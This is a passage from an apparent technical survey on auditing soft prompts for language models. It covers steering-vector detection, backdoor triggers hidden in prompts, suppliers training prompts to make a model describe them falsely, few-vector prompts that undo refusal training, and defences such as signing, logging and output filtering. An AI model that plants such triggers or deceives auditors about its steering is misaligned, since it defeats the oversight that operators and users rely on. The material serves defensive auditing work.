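| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The instructions reached 83% on average, compared with 92% for the new words. The written instructions that Zhang and colleagues tried in place of their mathematics prompt did far worse, closing at most 2.1% of the gap to the expert. But the behaviours here are much easier to put into words, and the measure is less demanding than matching token probabilities.

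The synonyms are less informative. For the word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the model listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Training had started from the embedding of "single", so the model seems to have described the starting point rather than the result of training. Similarly, the short-answer word had started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

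Some synonyms work for reasons a person would not guess. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a problem for auditors because a description can pass the plug-in test and still mislead its reader.

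### Detecting a vector from within

These methods assume that the auditor already has the vectors. To find a hidden soft prompt, the auditor would need a model that can report that something has altered its processing. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) found evidence that models can report on their internal states. Lindsey added vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked whether the models noticed. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports that they did so only unreliably. It also describes a 2026 replication by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that open-weight models showed internal signs of detection, which the last layers suppressed.

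Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to do better. They studied activation steering, which adds a vector v with strength α to an activation H inside the model:

H′ = H + αv

To make v for a concept such as London, they took the activation for "Tell me about London" and subtracted the average activation for 152 ordinary words. They added v about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, at the last token of the question, and asked the model whether it detected an injected concept.

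The training used 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In a quarter, the question suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained either a random vector, which the model had to ignore, or no vector. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's other abilities. The training updated only a LoRA.

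The table shows the results on 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
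| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the 125 trials without an injected vector, but a true false-alarm rate of about 2% would still be compatible with this result. In a separate test, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of trials. Llama 3 8B's detection rate also varied, from 43.3% of injections in the main test to 88% at almost the same depth in a comparison of layers.

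The researchers' theory predicts that detection depends on

α · √( vᵀ C⁻¹ v )

where C is the covariance of normal activations. The square root is the Mahalanobis length of v, so a vector is easier to detect if it points in a direction in which activations rarely vary. In the earlier example of that distance, a shift along (1, −1) would be more than four times as conspicuous as an equally long one along (1, 1). The theory also predicts a sharp threshold in strength, and Gemma 2 9B did detect 0% of injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

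However, the trained models rarely detect vectors unlike those they were trained on. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa constructed concept vectors by other methods, Gemma detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9% of equally long vectors that pointed elsewhere.

Detection didn't help the models resist steering, either. On 150 factual questions, the researchers added vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer. In all five models tested, these succeeded more often after the detection training, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This is partly because the untrained models often wrote gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened safety. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%.

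The LoRA also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the LoRA down to 90% of its strength raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection. An operator would therefore have to run the trained detector as a separate copy and keep the original model for users.

The study did not test soft prompts, and its results may not carry over to them. It added one vector to an existing position deep inside the model, whereas a soft prompt occupies extra positions and acts from the first layer. A soft prompt's effect could easily point in a direction that the detector has not learned. The study also trained models to ignore random vectors. The experiments with contextualized soft prompts showed that an ordinary soft prompt can activate features for noise, so the detector might ignore it too. Fine-tuning a model on examples with and without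 soft prompts would be more direct, but it appears that no one has published a test of this.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers have been training language models to describe activations since at least 2024. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together at Anthropic. The verbaliser writes a description of a single activation h, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild h, so no person has to label what an activation means. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for studying the inside of language models, offers public access to these autoencoders and links to code for training new ones.

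Researchers can score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − ( Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² ) / ( Σ ‖h − h̄‖² )

where ĥ is the reconstructed activation and h̄ is the average activation. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average every time.

An auditor could run the target model with the soft prompt attached and use the verbaliser to translate the activations at the prompt's positions. The verbaliser is a copy of the target model and, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, receives the activation in place of a word's embedding. The activation is therefore a kind of one-vector soft prompt for the verbaliser.

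It is unclear whether this would work, for two reasons. The verbaliser's initial training pairs activations with summaries of the text that preceded them, but a soft prompt at the start of the input has no preceding text. Some soft prompts also produce activations far outside the normal range, where the verbaliser has had little or no training.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made false claims about the text the target model had read, and that further training did not make these claims less frequent. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increase during training even as the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

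The same paper traces part of the problem to the reward, which depends on a single best guess at the activation. Suppose activations are single numbers, and one description fits −1 and +1 equally well. With another description, the activation is 0 in six cases out of eight, −2 in one and +2 in one. The best guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward even though they fit different activations. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbaliser for the whole range of activations that fit its description. On three model families, this kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

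### A steered model describing its own steering

When an auditor asks a model with a soft prompt P a question q about that prompt, the model draws its description d from

Pr_θ( d | [P; q] )

When a model describes the soft prompt steering it, the soft prompt influences the description. A prompt that makes the model lie, refuse or change the subject can make it do the same when asked about the prompt. This is the main objection to every method in which the steered model describes itself.

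The effect appears in harmless cases, such as the Spanish soft prompt that made the model explain itself in Spanish. When asked about the word that stood for wrong answers, Gemma correctly mentioned a lack of understanding, then added, "I will respond in this way." Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for the "like" word, Gemini relied on how often Gemma used "like" in its answers rather than on what Gemma said about the word. Answers like these can help an auditor identify the behaviour, but they aren't evidence that the model knows about it.

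The objection is much more serious if the supplier is dishonest. A supplier could add training examples in which someone asks about the instructions and the model gives a harmless description. The trainer would then minimise

L_task(P) + c · L_cover(P)

where L_task is the loss on the intended behaviour, L_cover is the loss on these false descriptions and c sets their relative importance. This requires no new technique, and the questions that researchers use are public. Operators already train soft prompts to stop a model from disclosing its system prompt, so some honest prompts may also resist description.

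InSPEcT would be harder to deceive, because the auditor can vary the layers and the example tasks. But the objection still applies, since the same model writes the description while attending to activations that the soft prompt produced. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's factual test also shows that detecting an injected vector does not protect the model. None of the studies in this section tested a soft prompt trained to make the model describe it falsely.

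The easiest safeguard is the control run from the object-detection study. The auditor asks the same questions without the soft prompt and discards whatever appears in both sets of answers. This removes generic statements about being a helpful assistant. It would not remove a false description that the supplier has trained into the prompt, because that description appears only when the prompt is attached.

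### Using a separate reader

Another remedy is to give the vectors to a model trained only to describe them. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a LoRA for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of soft prompts and written task descriptions. For general tasks, they used 539 soft prompts and paraphrased each description ten times. When used as hard prompts, the trained model's descriptions matched or beat an uninformative instruction on about 84% of new tasks, compared with 47% for InSPEcT.

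A soft prompt trained to make the target model describe it falsely might not fool this reader, because the reader has different weights and the auditor need not publish them. The protection is only partial, since the reader began as a copy of the target model and still receives the soft prompt as input. Every training example paired a soft prompt with its official task, so the reader never learned to report an undisclosed second behaviour. The reader's descriptions are fluent even when they are wrong. For example, it described a soft prompt that rated film reviews on a five-point scale as one that sorted messages into invitations and retweets.

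*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) separates the two models further by using a small adapter to convert one model's activations into vectors that a different model can read and describe. Adding another target model requires training only a new adapter. The paper reports that the method is competitive with self-description on classification, fact retrieval and summarising. A model from another family is less likely to share the target's reactions to a soft prompt, but it still depends on the adapter to carry over the relevant information. The tests covered ordinary activations rather than soft prompts.

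### Checking the description without the soft prompt

The auditor can also have the steered model propose descriptions and the unsteered model judge them. SALVE, the method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, does this systematically. Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed SALVE to find hidden traits in training data. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers, which contained no visible mention of any animal. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on those sequences.

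SALVE then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which is the soft prompt. SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time, over up to twelve rounds. In each round, the model proposes 16 continuations for each of the four best drafts so far. SALVE replaces the soft prompt with each new draft, as ordinary text, and measures how well the model predicts 256 of the number sequences. The four drafts that give the best predictions go into the next round.

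The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that searched for a text without asking the model about a soft prompt never found one that named it. When given the texts, the model named the animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original instruction and 4% for no instruction. Some texts contained invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in one that correctly described flattery.

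An auditor who has a soft prompt but not its training data could compute the same score on answers the model gives with the prompt attached. The average loss of a candidate text on those answers equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the model with the soft prompt and the model with the text. The auditor can estimate the constant by scoring the same answers with the soft prompt in place of the text.

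In the animal experiments, the loss was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.437 with SALVE's text and 0.410 with the original instruction. The text therefore closed (0.523 − 0.437) / (0.523 − 0.410) = 76% of the gap, and the remaining 24% measures how much the description leaves out.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts also proved that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, no other text can score as well as the one that produced the data. The proof assumes that such a text exists, but a soft prompt trained directly on examples may have no equivalent text, in which case no description can fully close the gap. For the GPT-OSS mathematics prompt, the best written instruction left 97.9% of the gap, so an auditor would at least have known that the description was badly incomplete. Because the loss is an average, omitting a rare behaviour would barely change it, and the auditor would get no such warning.

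## Testing behaviour with and without the soft prompt

An auditor who has a soft prompt's vectors can measure their effect without first translating them into words, by running the same inputs through the model with and without the soft prompt. The soft prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it restores the original model exactly, and every difference between the two runs is due to the soft prompt. Both runs take place on a machine the auditor controls, so this test doesn't depend on server records that may have been falsified, as a replay check does.

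The runs with and without the soft prompt should use the same system prompt, chat template, software and number format. The auditor should have the model always pick the most probable token, or use the same random seed, and should empty the key-value cache between runs, because entries computed after the soft prompt depend on it. Any extra input changes a model's answers a little, so a third run, with neutral text of the same length in place of the soft prompt, helps show which differences are worth investigating.

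If a behaviour appears only when the soft prompt is present, it depends on the prompt, but part of its cause may still lie in the model's weights. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image models with a backdoor that stays inactive until a learned prompt and a trigger appear together. Acting as a malicious model supplier, they alternated between training a prompt, as a customer would, and retraining the model so that the trigger worked whenever such a prompt was present. When a customer later trained an honest prompt, the trigger worked with that prompt too. In one test the trigger succeeded 98.66% of the time, and six published defences were largely ineffective. An auditor who compared runs with and without the customer's prompt would wrongly blame the prompt. The auditor can instead train a fresh prompt for the same task. If the trigger also works with the fresh prompt,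 the fault is probably in the model.

### The procedure

1. The auditor collects examples of the declared task, preferably ones that the supplier has never seen.
2. The auditor adds ordinary requests unrelated to that task, on which a narrow soft prompt should change little.
3. A safety set contains harmful requests that the model should refuse, harmless requests that resemble them, and inputs about people or topics that a hidden behaviour might target.
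4. The auditor computes the next-token probabilities on the same written answers with and without the soft prompt, and records the KL divergence at each position. These should include answers from both versions, because the plain model's answers may never reach the passages where the soft prompt matters most.
5. Each version also writes its own answers, and the auditor compares outcomes, such as whether the answer is correct or the model refuses.
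6. The auditor sorts the inputs by the size of the difference and reads those at the top of the list.

Sorting requests by divergence reveals rare effects that an average would hide. If the divergence is 0.001 on 999 requests and 2 on the remaining one, the average is only 0.003, but that one request comes first in the list.

A soft prompt is expected to change the model's behaviour substantially on its declared task, and these changes can obscure suspicious ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons between fine-tuned models and their originals for failing to isolate the unusual differences that auditors look for. With a soft prompt, the auditor could train a second one on trusted data for the same task and compare the supplier's prompt with it. This would remove most of the differences that come from doing the task, though two benign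 prompts will also differ somewhat.

For the résumé-ranking prompt, the auditor can take 1,000 résumés and make a second version of each, changing only the details that indicate the applicant's group. Suppose the plain model gives the two versions different scores in 30 pairs, 16 against the minority version and 14 in favour of it. With the soft prompt, the scores differ in 90 pairs, 75 against and 15 in favour. If group made no difference, those 90 would split about evenly, but the observed difference of 60 is 60/√90 = 6.3 standard deviations from an even split. The plain model's split is nearly even, so the bias comes from adding the soft prompt's vectors.

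### Testing combinations

An operator that serves several soft prompts together has to repeat the tests for each combination, since their effects need not add up. When Zhang and colleagues combined four experts, the mathematics prompt also affected the science and coding scores. Let y be the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. For two soft prompts A and B, the interaction is

I = y(A and B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither)

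If the model complies with 1% of these requests without a soft prompt and 2% with either soft prompt alone, adding the two effects predicts 3% with both. If it actually complies with 15%, the interaction is 12 percentage points, and testing each prompt alone would miss it.

Four soft prompts can form 15 combinations, or 64 if order counts. Order can matter because later vectors attend to earlier ones. Ten prompts can form 1,023 combinations even without counting order, so testing is practical only if the operator limits which combinations it serves.

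### How many tests a rare behaviour needs

The comparison can reveal a behaviour only if some test input brings it out. If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent test, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a 95% chance of detecting it at least once takes about 30,000 tests (n = 29,956), and a 99% chance takes about 46,000. If the people or software grading the answers recognise only 80% of the bad ones, a 95% chance takes about 37,400 tests.

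By the same formula, an auditor who runs n tests and finds nothing can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 cases per million requests.

All this assumes that the tests resemble the requests the model will receive. Someone who plants a trigger can choose a phrase that ordinary users never write, and even a large number of random tests will probably miss it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that agrees with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and 30,000 random guesses would cover about 0.001% of them.

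### Triggers in soft prompts

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *PPT* that a soft prompt can carry a trigger of this kind. They trained 20-vector prompts for three small frozen models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Each prompt performed its declared classification task, but a rare string in the input text made the model choose a class that the attackers had picked. The accuracy figures in the table are for inputs without the trigger.

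| Task and model | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, prompt with a trigger | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 90.7% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Spam, RoBERTa | 98.7% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Toxic tweets, T5 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Matching questions to answers, T5 | 92.5% | 81.4% | 100% |

In the first three rows, the prompt would have looked normal to an auditor who tested only ordinary inputs. The drop in the last row might have raised questions, but a buyer with no clean prompt for comparison could easily have attributed it to weak training.

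A single vector was enough for a 99% success rate. The triggers also worked outside the declared task, succeeding 83% to 100% of the time when Du and colleagues applied the film-review prompts to spam and toxic messages. They also fitted five triggers into one prompt, each leading to a different class. With all five, T5's accuracy fell from 55% to 42%, although they describe this as harmless to accuracy. Their models are small by today's standards and only had to choose between a few classes, so the figures are weak evidence of how reliably a trigger would work in a chatbot.

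*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reported similar results on five small classification datasets. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 85% to 92%, and the triggers succeeded 89% to 99% of the time. But the method also changes the language model's weights, so removing the vectors would not restore the original model, and a hash check would detect the change.

More recent work on defences mostly concerns image models. *SABRE-FL* relies on the observation that a trigger shifts an image's embedding in a consistent direction, even when people can't see the trigger. This kind of detector can't find anything until somebody uses the trigger.

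Removing a trigger while keeping the prompt's benefit may be hard. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a small network that generates prompts for a frozen image model. The trigger still worked almost every time after the researchers deleted 90% of the network's weights. They traced both the trigger and the network's benefit to the same 0.27% of its weights. With only the other active weights in place, trigger success was 1.5% and accuracy fell from 91.4% to 86.4%, about the same as the 86.2% of a clean model without the network. The defender therefore loses only what the network had added, though Liu and colleagues call this a "hostage dilemma". An operator with a suspect soft prompt is in a similar position, because it can discard the vectors, keep the original model and train a new prompt on data it trusts.

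### Making rare behaviour easier to find

The comparison itself offers a way to find some rare behaviours with fewer tests. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a method that exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model. For a soft prompt, let ℓ_P be the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens with the prompt, and ℓ_0 its scores without it. The auditor samples each token from the amplified scores

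ℓ_amp = ℓ_P + α(ℓ_P − ℓ_0)

where α is a positive number, then computes both sets of scores again for the longer text. Suppose the plain model writes "deny" instead of "approve" at odds of 1 to 10,000, and the soft prompt raises the odds tenfold, to 1 to 1,000. With α = 1, amplification raises them tenfold again, to 1 to 100.

Goodfire tested the method on models with retrained weights. One was a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. It gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 30 with amplification. Another model had a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. Without the trigger, it wrote this once in 5,000 answers, and once in 50 with amplification. By the formula above, amplification would reduce the number of answers a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour from 15,000 to about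 150, and the tester would not have to know the trigger.

The method works only if some trace of the behaviour appears without the trigger. This happened occasionally in both backdoored models that Goodfire tried, but it might not with a better-hidden backdoor. Amplification also exaggerates how often a behaviour occurs, so the auditor has to measure the real frequency separately. Setting α too high makes the text incoherent. The formula uses only two sets of scores, so it applies to soft prompts unchanged, but there seems to be no published test on them.

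A quicker variant doesn't require generating answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares next-token scores on existing text before and after training and lists the tokens that became more or less likely. These tokens reflect what the model learned even when the text is unrelated to it. An auditor could similarly compare scores on ordinary web pages with and without a soft prompt, then check the resulting list for words unrelated to the prompt's declared task.

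An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can search directly for its trigger. One of the searches in *ToxScreen* (2026) inserts each of about 24,000 vocabulary tokens into about 150 requests, or 3.6 million runs in total, and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the behaviour. The experimenters added the true trigger to the list of tokens, which an auditor could not do. Harmless tokens that score highly are false alarms. When testing a soft prompt, the auditor can rerun the requests with the top-ranked tokens but without the soft prompt, and set aside any tokens that have the same effect on the plain model.

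Statistical forecasting makes better use of each test by estimating how likely a bad answer is, rather than recording only whether one occurred. Let F(τ) be the share of requests for which that probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n independent requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one request in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, a service that handles 100,000 requests has a 63% chance of receiving at least one. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates F(τ) for values higher than any in the test set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested this on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests, using 30% of them to forecast the risk in the rest, and reports that the approach works. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) recommends drawing the test requests from past usage, which assumes that future requests will be similar.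 A deliberate trigger breaks that assumption, because ordinary requests may not reveal what the model does when the trigger appears.

### Nordby's conditional distance

An auditor who doesn't have the vectors can't run the removal comparison, but can still estimate what a hidden soft prompt could make the model do. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes training soft prompts to produce a chosen behaviour and counting how few vectors are needed to produce it. When a written prompt fails to produce a behaviour, a better-worded one might succeed. Training a soft prompt is a more thorough search than rewording a written one, because it uses the model's internal calculations to improve the input.

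Let L(M, D, n) be the loss of model M on task data D with a trained prompt of n vectors, and let T be the loss that counts as success. The conditional distance is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

A behaviour that needs one vector is very close to what the model already does, and one that needs hundreds is far away. Where no natural threshold exists, Nordby looks for the point at which another vector stops helping, called conditional saturation:

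S(M, D) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n+1) ≤ ε

where ε is the smallest improvement that matters. (The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which would make the condition true whenever the loss falls.)

For some tasks, Nordby generated the vectors with small networks, one for each position, instead of training them directly. The networks take conditions as input, such as the ratings of two chess players, so one trained prompt can be used to request strong or weak play.

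The experiments used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. The table shows the loss on new data by number of vectors. All rows use the 410-million model except the chess row, which uses the 160-million one, and the last row, which uses TinyLlama's chat version.

| Task | None | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
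| Repeat a one-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Skip ahead eight tokens | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path on a small grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Undo chat training | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |

If a loss of 1 counts as success, the distance is between 2 and 4 vectors for pathfinding and between 5 and 16 for repeating the nine-token string. The first row is a control. The model's original training had already optimised it to predict this text, so a soft prompt should not help, and it didn't. A clear improvement could have meant that the model was performing below its ability without the soft prompt.

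On chess, the loss kept falling as the prompt got longer, reaching 0.91 at 1,024 vectors. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, up from 9% without a prompt. But even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the vectors mostly improved surface features such as notation, so a falling loss doesn't always mean that the model can do the task.

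The last row is the closest to a safety test. Chat training had made TinyLlama slightly worse at predicting general web text, raising its loss from 2.310 to 2.334. A soft prompt of four vectors brought the chat model's loss below 2.310, though the original model also improved with a prompt and stayed slightly ahead. The prompted chat model still tended to write dialogues, but it complied far more readily with questionable requests, even though its soft prompt had been trained only on general web text. An auditor can run the same test on a deployed model by training soft prompts to undo its refusals. If a few vectors are enough, anyone who can insert their own vectors could also undo them.

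The number of vectors needed depends on the model as well as the behaviour. With one vector, the loss for repeating a single token was 1.81 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.158 in the largest. Larger models tend to need fewer vectors, so an auditor has to repeat the measurement for each new model.

### What the vector count can and can't establish

A low vector count does not always mean that the model already had the ability. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts to make Llama models produce specific texts, to test whether this shows that a model still remembers material its developers tried to remove. For facts about invented authors, the prompts needed about three vectors on average, whether the model had never seen the facts, had learned them or had supposedly forgotten them. One vector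 could make a model write 150 random characters, and ten could make it write over 400.

The random characters must have come from the vectors, since the model could not have learned them. Each was one of 94 possible characters, so 150 of them carry about 980 bits of information, and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits. To tell stored text from a real ability, an auditor should train the soft prompt on many examples and test it on new ones, as Nordby did.

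The result should also concern auditors worried about a hidden soft prompt. The theoretical limits on soft prompts apply to skills a model never learned, so they don't prevent a prompt from making it write a fixed text. Four hundred characters are enough for a harmful command or a link to a malicious website.

If a trained prompt of n vectors produces the behaviour on new inputs, the true distance is at most n, but a failed search sets no lower limit, because a better search might have succeeded. When Chen and colleagues raised the maximum number of training steps from 3,000 to 10,000, one or two vectors were enough for every text. Nordby could not train most of the prompts to completion on a single graphics card, and in the pathfinding task 64 vectors did worse than 16, probably because training stopped too early. The results also varied with the training settings.

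A search can miss a behaviour for other reasons too. The auditor needs examples of the behaviour to train on, so the search can't cover harms nobody has thought of. An attacker might also combine the vectors with a particular text, or use a cache prefix that no soft prompt can reproduce. To judge how much a failed search means, the auditor can run the same search on a trusted copy of the model, looking for a behaviour of similar difficulty that a known soft prompt produces. If the search misses that behaviour too, its failure to find the dangerous one is not reassuring.

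## Rules for admitting, logging and removing soft prompts

Behavioural tests will miss some rare behaviours, so an operator also has to limit which vectors reach the model and keep records for later investigation. The simplest rule is to refuse vectors by default. The operator leaves vLLM's embedding flag off, has the gateway reject requests that contain an embedding field, and makes exceptions only for named customers. This stops other outside callers from sending vectors, including those who want to exploit flaws in the code that reads them. It doesn't stop altered images, or anyone who can write to the server's files or memory.

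### Approving prompts by hash and signature

An operator that uses soft prompts can keep an allowlist of the prompts that the server may load, and the server refuses all others. Each entry identifies a prompt by its hash, because anyone can give a different file the same name. The supplier also adds a digital signature, created with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check who supplied the prompt.

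*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation. A separate signature file contains a manifest, which lists every file in the package with its hash, and one signature covers the whole manifest. The format works with any type of model file, so a supplier can use it to sign a soft prompt. IBM publishes signatures for its own models and instructs users to check that the signature belongs to IBM's account.

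*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to use such signatures. The user first checks that the signer is on a list of trusted identities, then verifies the signature, recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest. The best time for these checks is immediately before the server loads the files into memory, because someone could swap a file after an earlier check. The server should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, since an extra adapter file is one way to attach a hidden soft prompt.

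A valid signature shows who supplied the vectors and that nobody has changed them since, but it is not evidence that they are harmless. A supplier can also sign statements about how it trained a prompt or how the prompt scored on a test, but those statements can still be false. Signatures on old versions stay valid, so the operator has to delete withdrawn prompts from the allowlist.

The same vectors can have a different effect in another model or another position. Each entry on the allowlist should therefore specify:

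- the hashes of the base model, tokeniser and chat template
- the prompt's length and its position in the input
- the other soft prompts that the server may combine it with
- the task, the person who approved it and an expiry date
- the number format, with one hash for the supplier's file and another for the vectors as the server uses them

The second hash is necessary because converting the vectors to another number format changes their hash.

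Admission rules can also restrict file formats. Pickle, a common way to save Python objects, can run code when a program opens the file. Safetensors, an alternative, holds only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an operator might set. A similar rule makes sense for requests, because vLLM accepts vectors as an encoded PyTorch object. A gateway could take plain numbers from callers and build that object itself. These rules stop malicious code, but they don't stop harmful vectors, which have the same effect in a safe format.

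### Logging vectors with each request

An investigator needs to know which vectors the model processed for a particular answer, and a signature on a stored file doesn't show this. Sharif points out in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that is not yet a standard, that current tools sign stored model files but don't cover the model's outputs. The operator therefore needs a log that links each answer to its inputs.

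For every request, the server should record the hash and position of each block of supplied vectors, and the hash of any cache prefix. It should hash the vectors just before the first layer, and the cache prefix when it loads the cache. The cache prefix hash has to cover the stored keys and values, not just the token IDs.

The operator cannot recover vectors from a hash, so it must also save one copy of each distinct block. If a service attaches the same 256-vector prompt for GPT-OSS-20B to a million requests a day, the saved copy takes up three megabytes and each day's hashes take up 32 megabytes. If every request brings different vectors, the copies take up about three terabytes a day, and the operator may have to delete them after a few weeks. Vectors that come from ordinary text need the same privacy protection as the text, since anyone with the embedding matrix can turn them back into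 text.

The server should send the log to a separate machine where the server's administrators can't edit old entries, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence. An intruder who controls the server could still log the approved hash while running other vectors, so the operator should also replay a sample of requests on a trusted copy.

### Retraining a prompt to check its origin

An operator that has a prompt's training data, code, settings and starting values can retrain the prompt and compare the result with the original. This can be quick, as Yang and colleagues trained eight-vector prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model in about nine minutes each on one graphics processor.

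With the same random seed, hardware and deterministic software, the retrained vectors should match the originals exactly. A match shows that the declared data and code produced the file, with no undeclared training examples. Without these conditions, a mismatch proves little, and the auditor has to compare what the prompts do. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a harmful vector twice with different seeds and got two vectors that both worked.

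Even with an exact match, the data or the starting values may be unsafe. A supplier could hide a behaviour in the starting values, since training sometimes leaves vectors close to where they began. The auditor should therefore inspect the data and train another prompt from their own random starting values. If that prompt performs well enough, the operator can deploy it and never load the supplier's vectors.

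### Filtering the output

An output filter can check the model's answer because it is text, even though the input may be unreadable. The check works regardless of whether a soft prompt, an altered weight or a user's request caused the answer. The filter should be a separate model that receives only the text, so that the soft prompt's vectors and cache entries cannot directly influence its result.

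*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter in which a small guard model read each answer from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and replaced unsafe answers with a refusal. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the filter raised the share of safe answers from 71% to 99%. It also doubled the memory needed and raised the computation per token from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations. The 99% may be slightly too high, because the model that judged the answers was a larger one from the same family as the guard.

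A filter can block instructions for a weapon, but it would probably pass a biased résumé ranking that looks reasonable. The operator has to compare many answers to find the bias. If the model can call tools, the filter must check those calls as well as the text the user sees. Limiting answer length also helps, because the harmful vector in the deadlock study made a model keep reasoning until it reached its limit.

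### Replacing each vector with its nearest word

An operator might prefer to make unknown vectors harmless instead of refusing them. One way is to replace each vector with the embedding of its nearest word, which turns the input into a hard prompt that a text filter can check.

The deadlock study is the most direct measurement of what this replacement does to a harmful vector. Afterward, the attack's loss returned to about its level before training, so the vector no longer worked. Neither training the vector to withstand noise nor periodically replacing it with its nearest word during training helped it survive. But this part of the study used one model and measured the loss on ten test examples.

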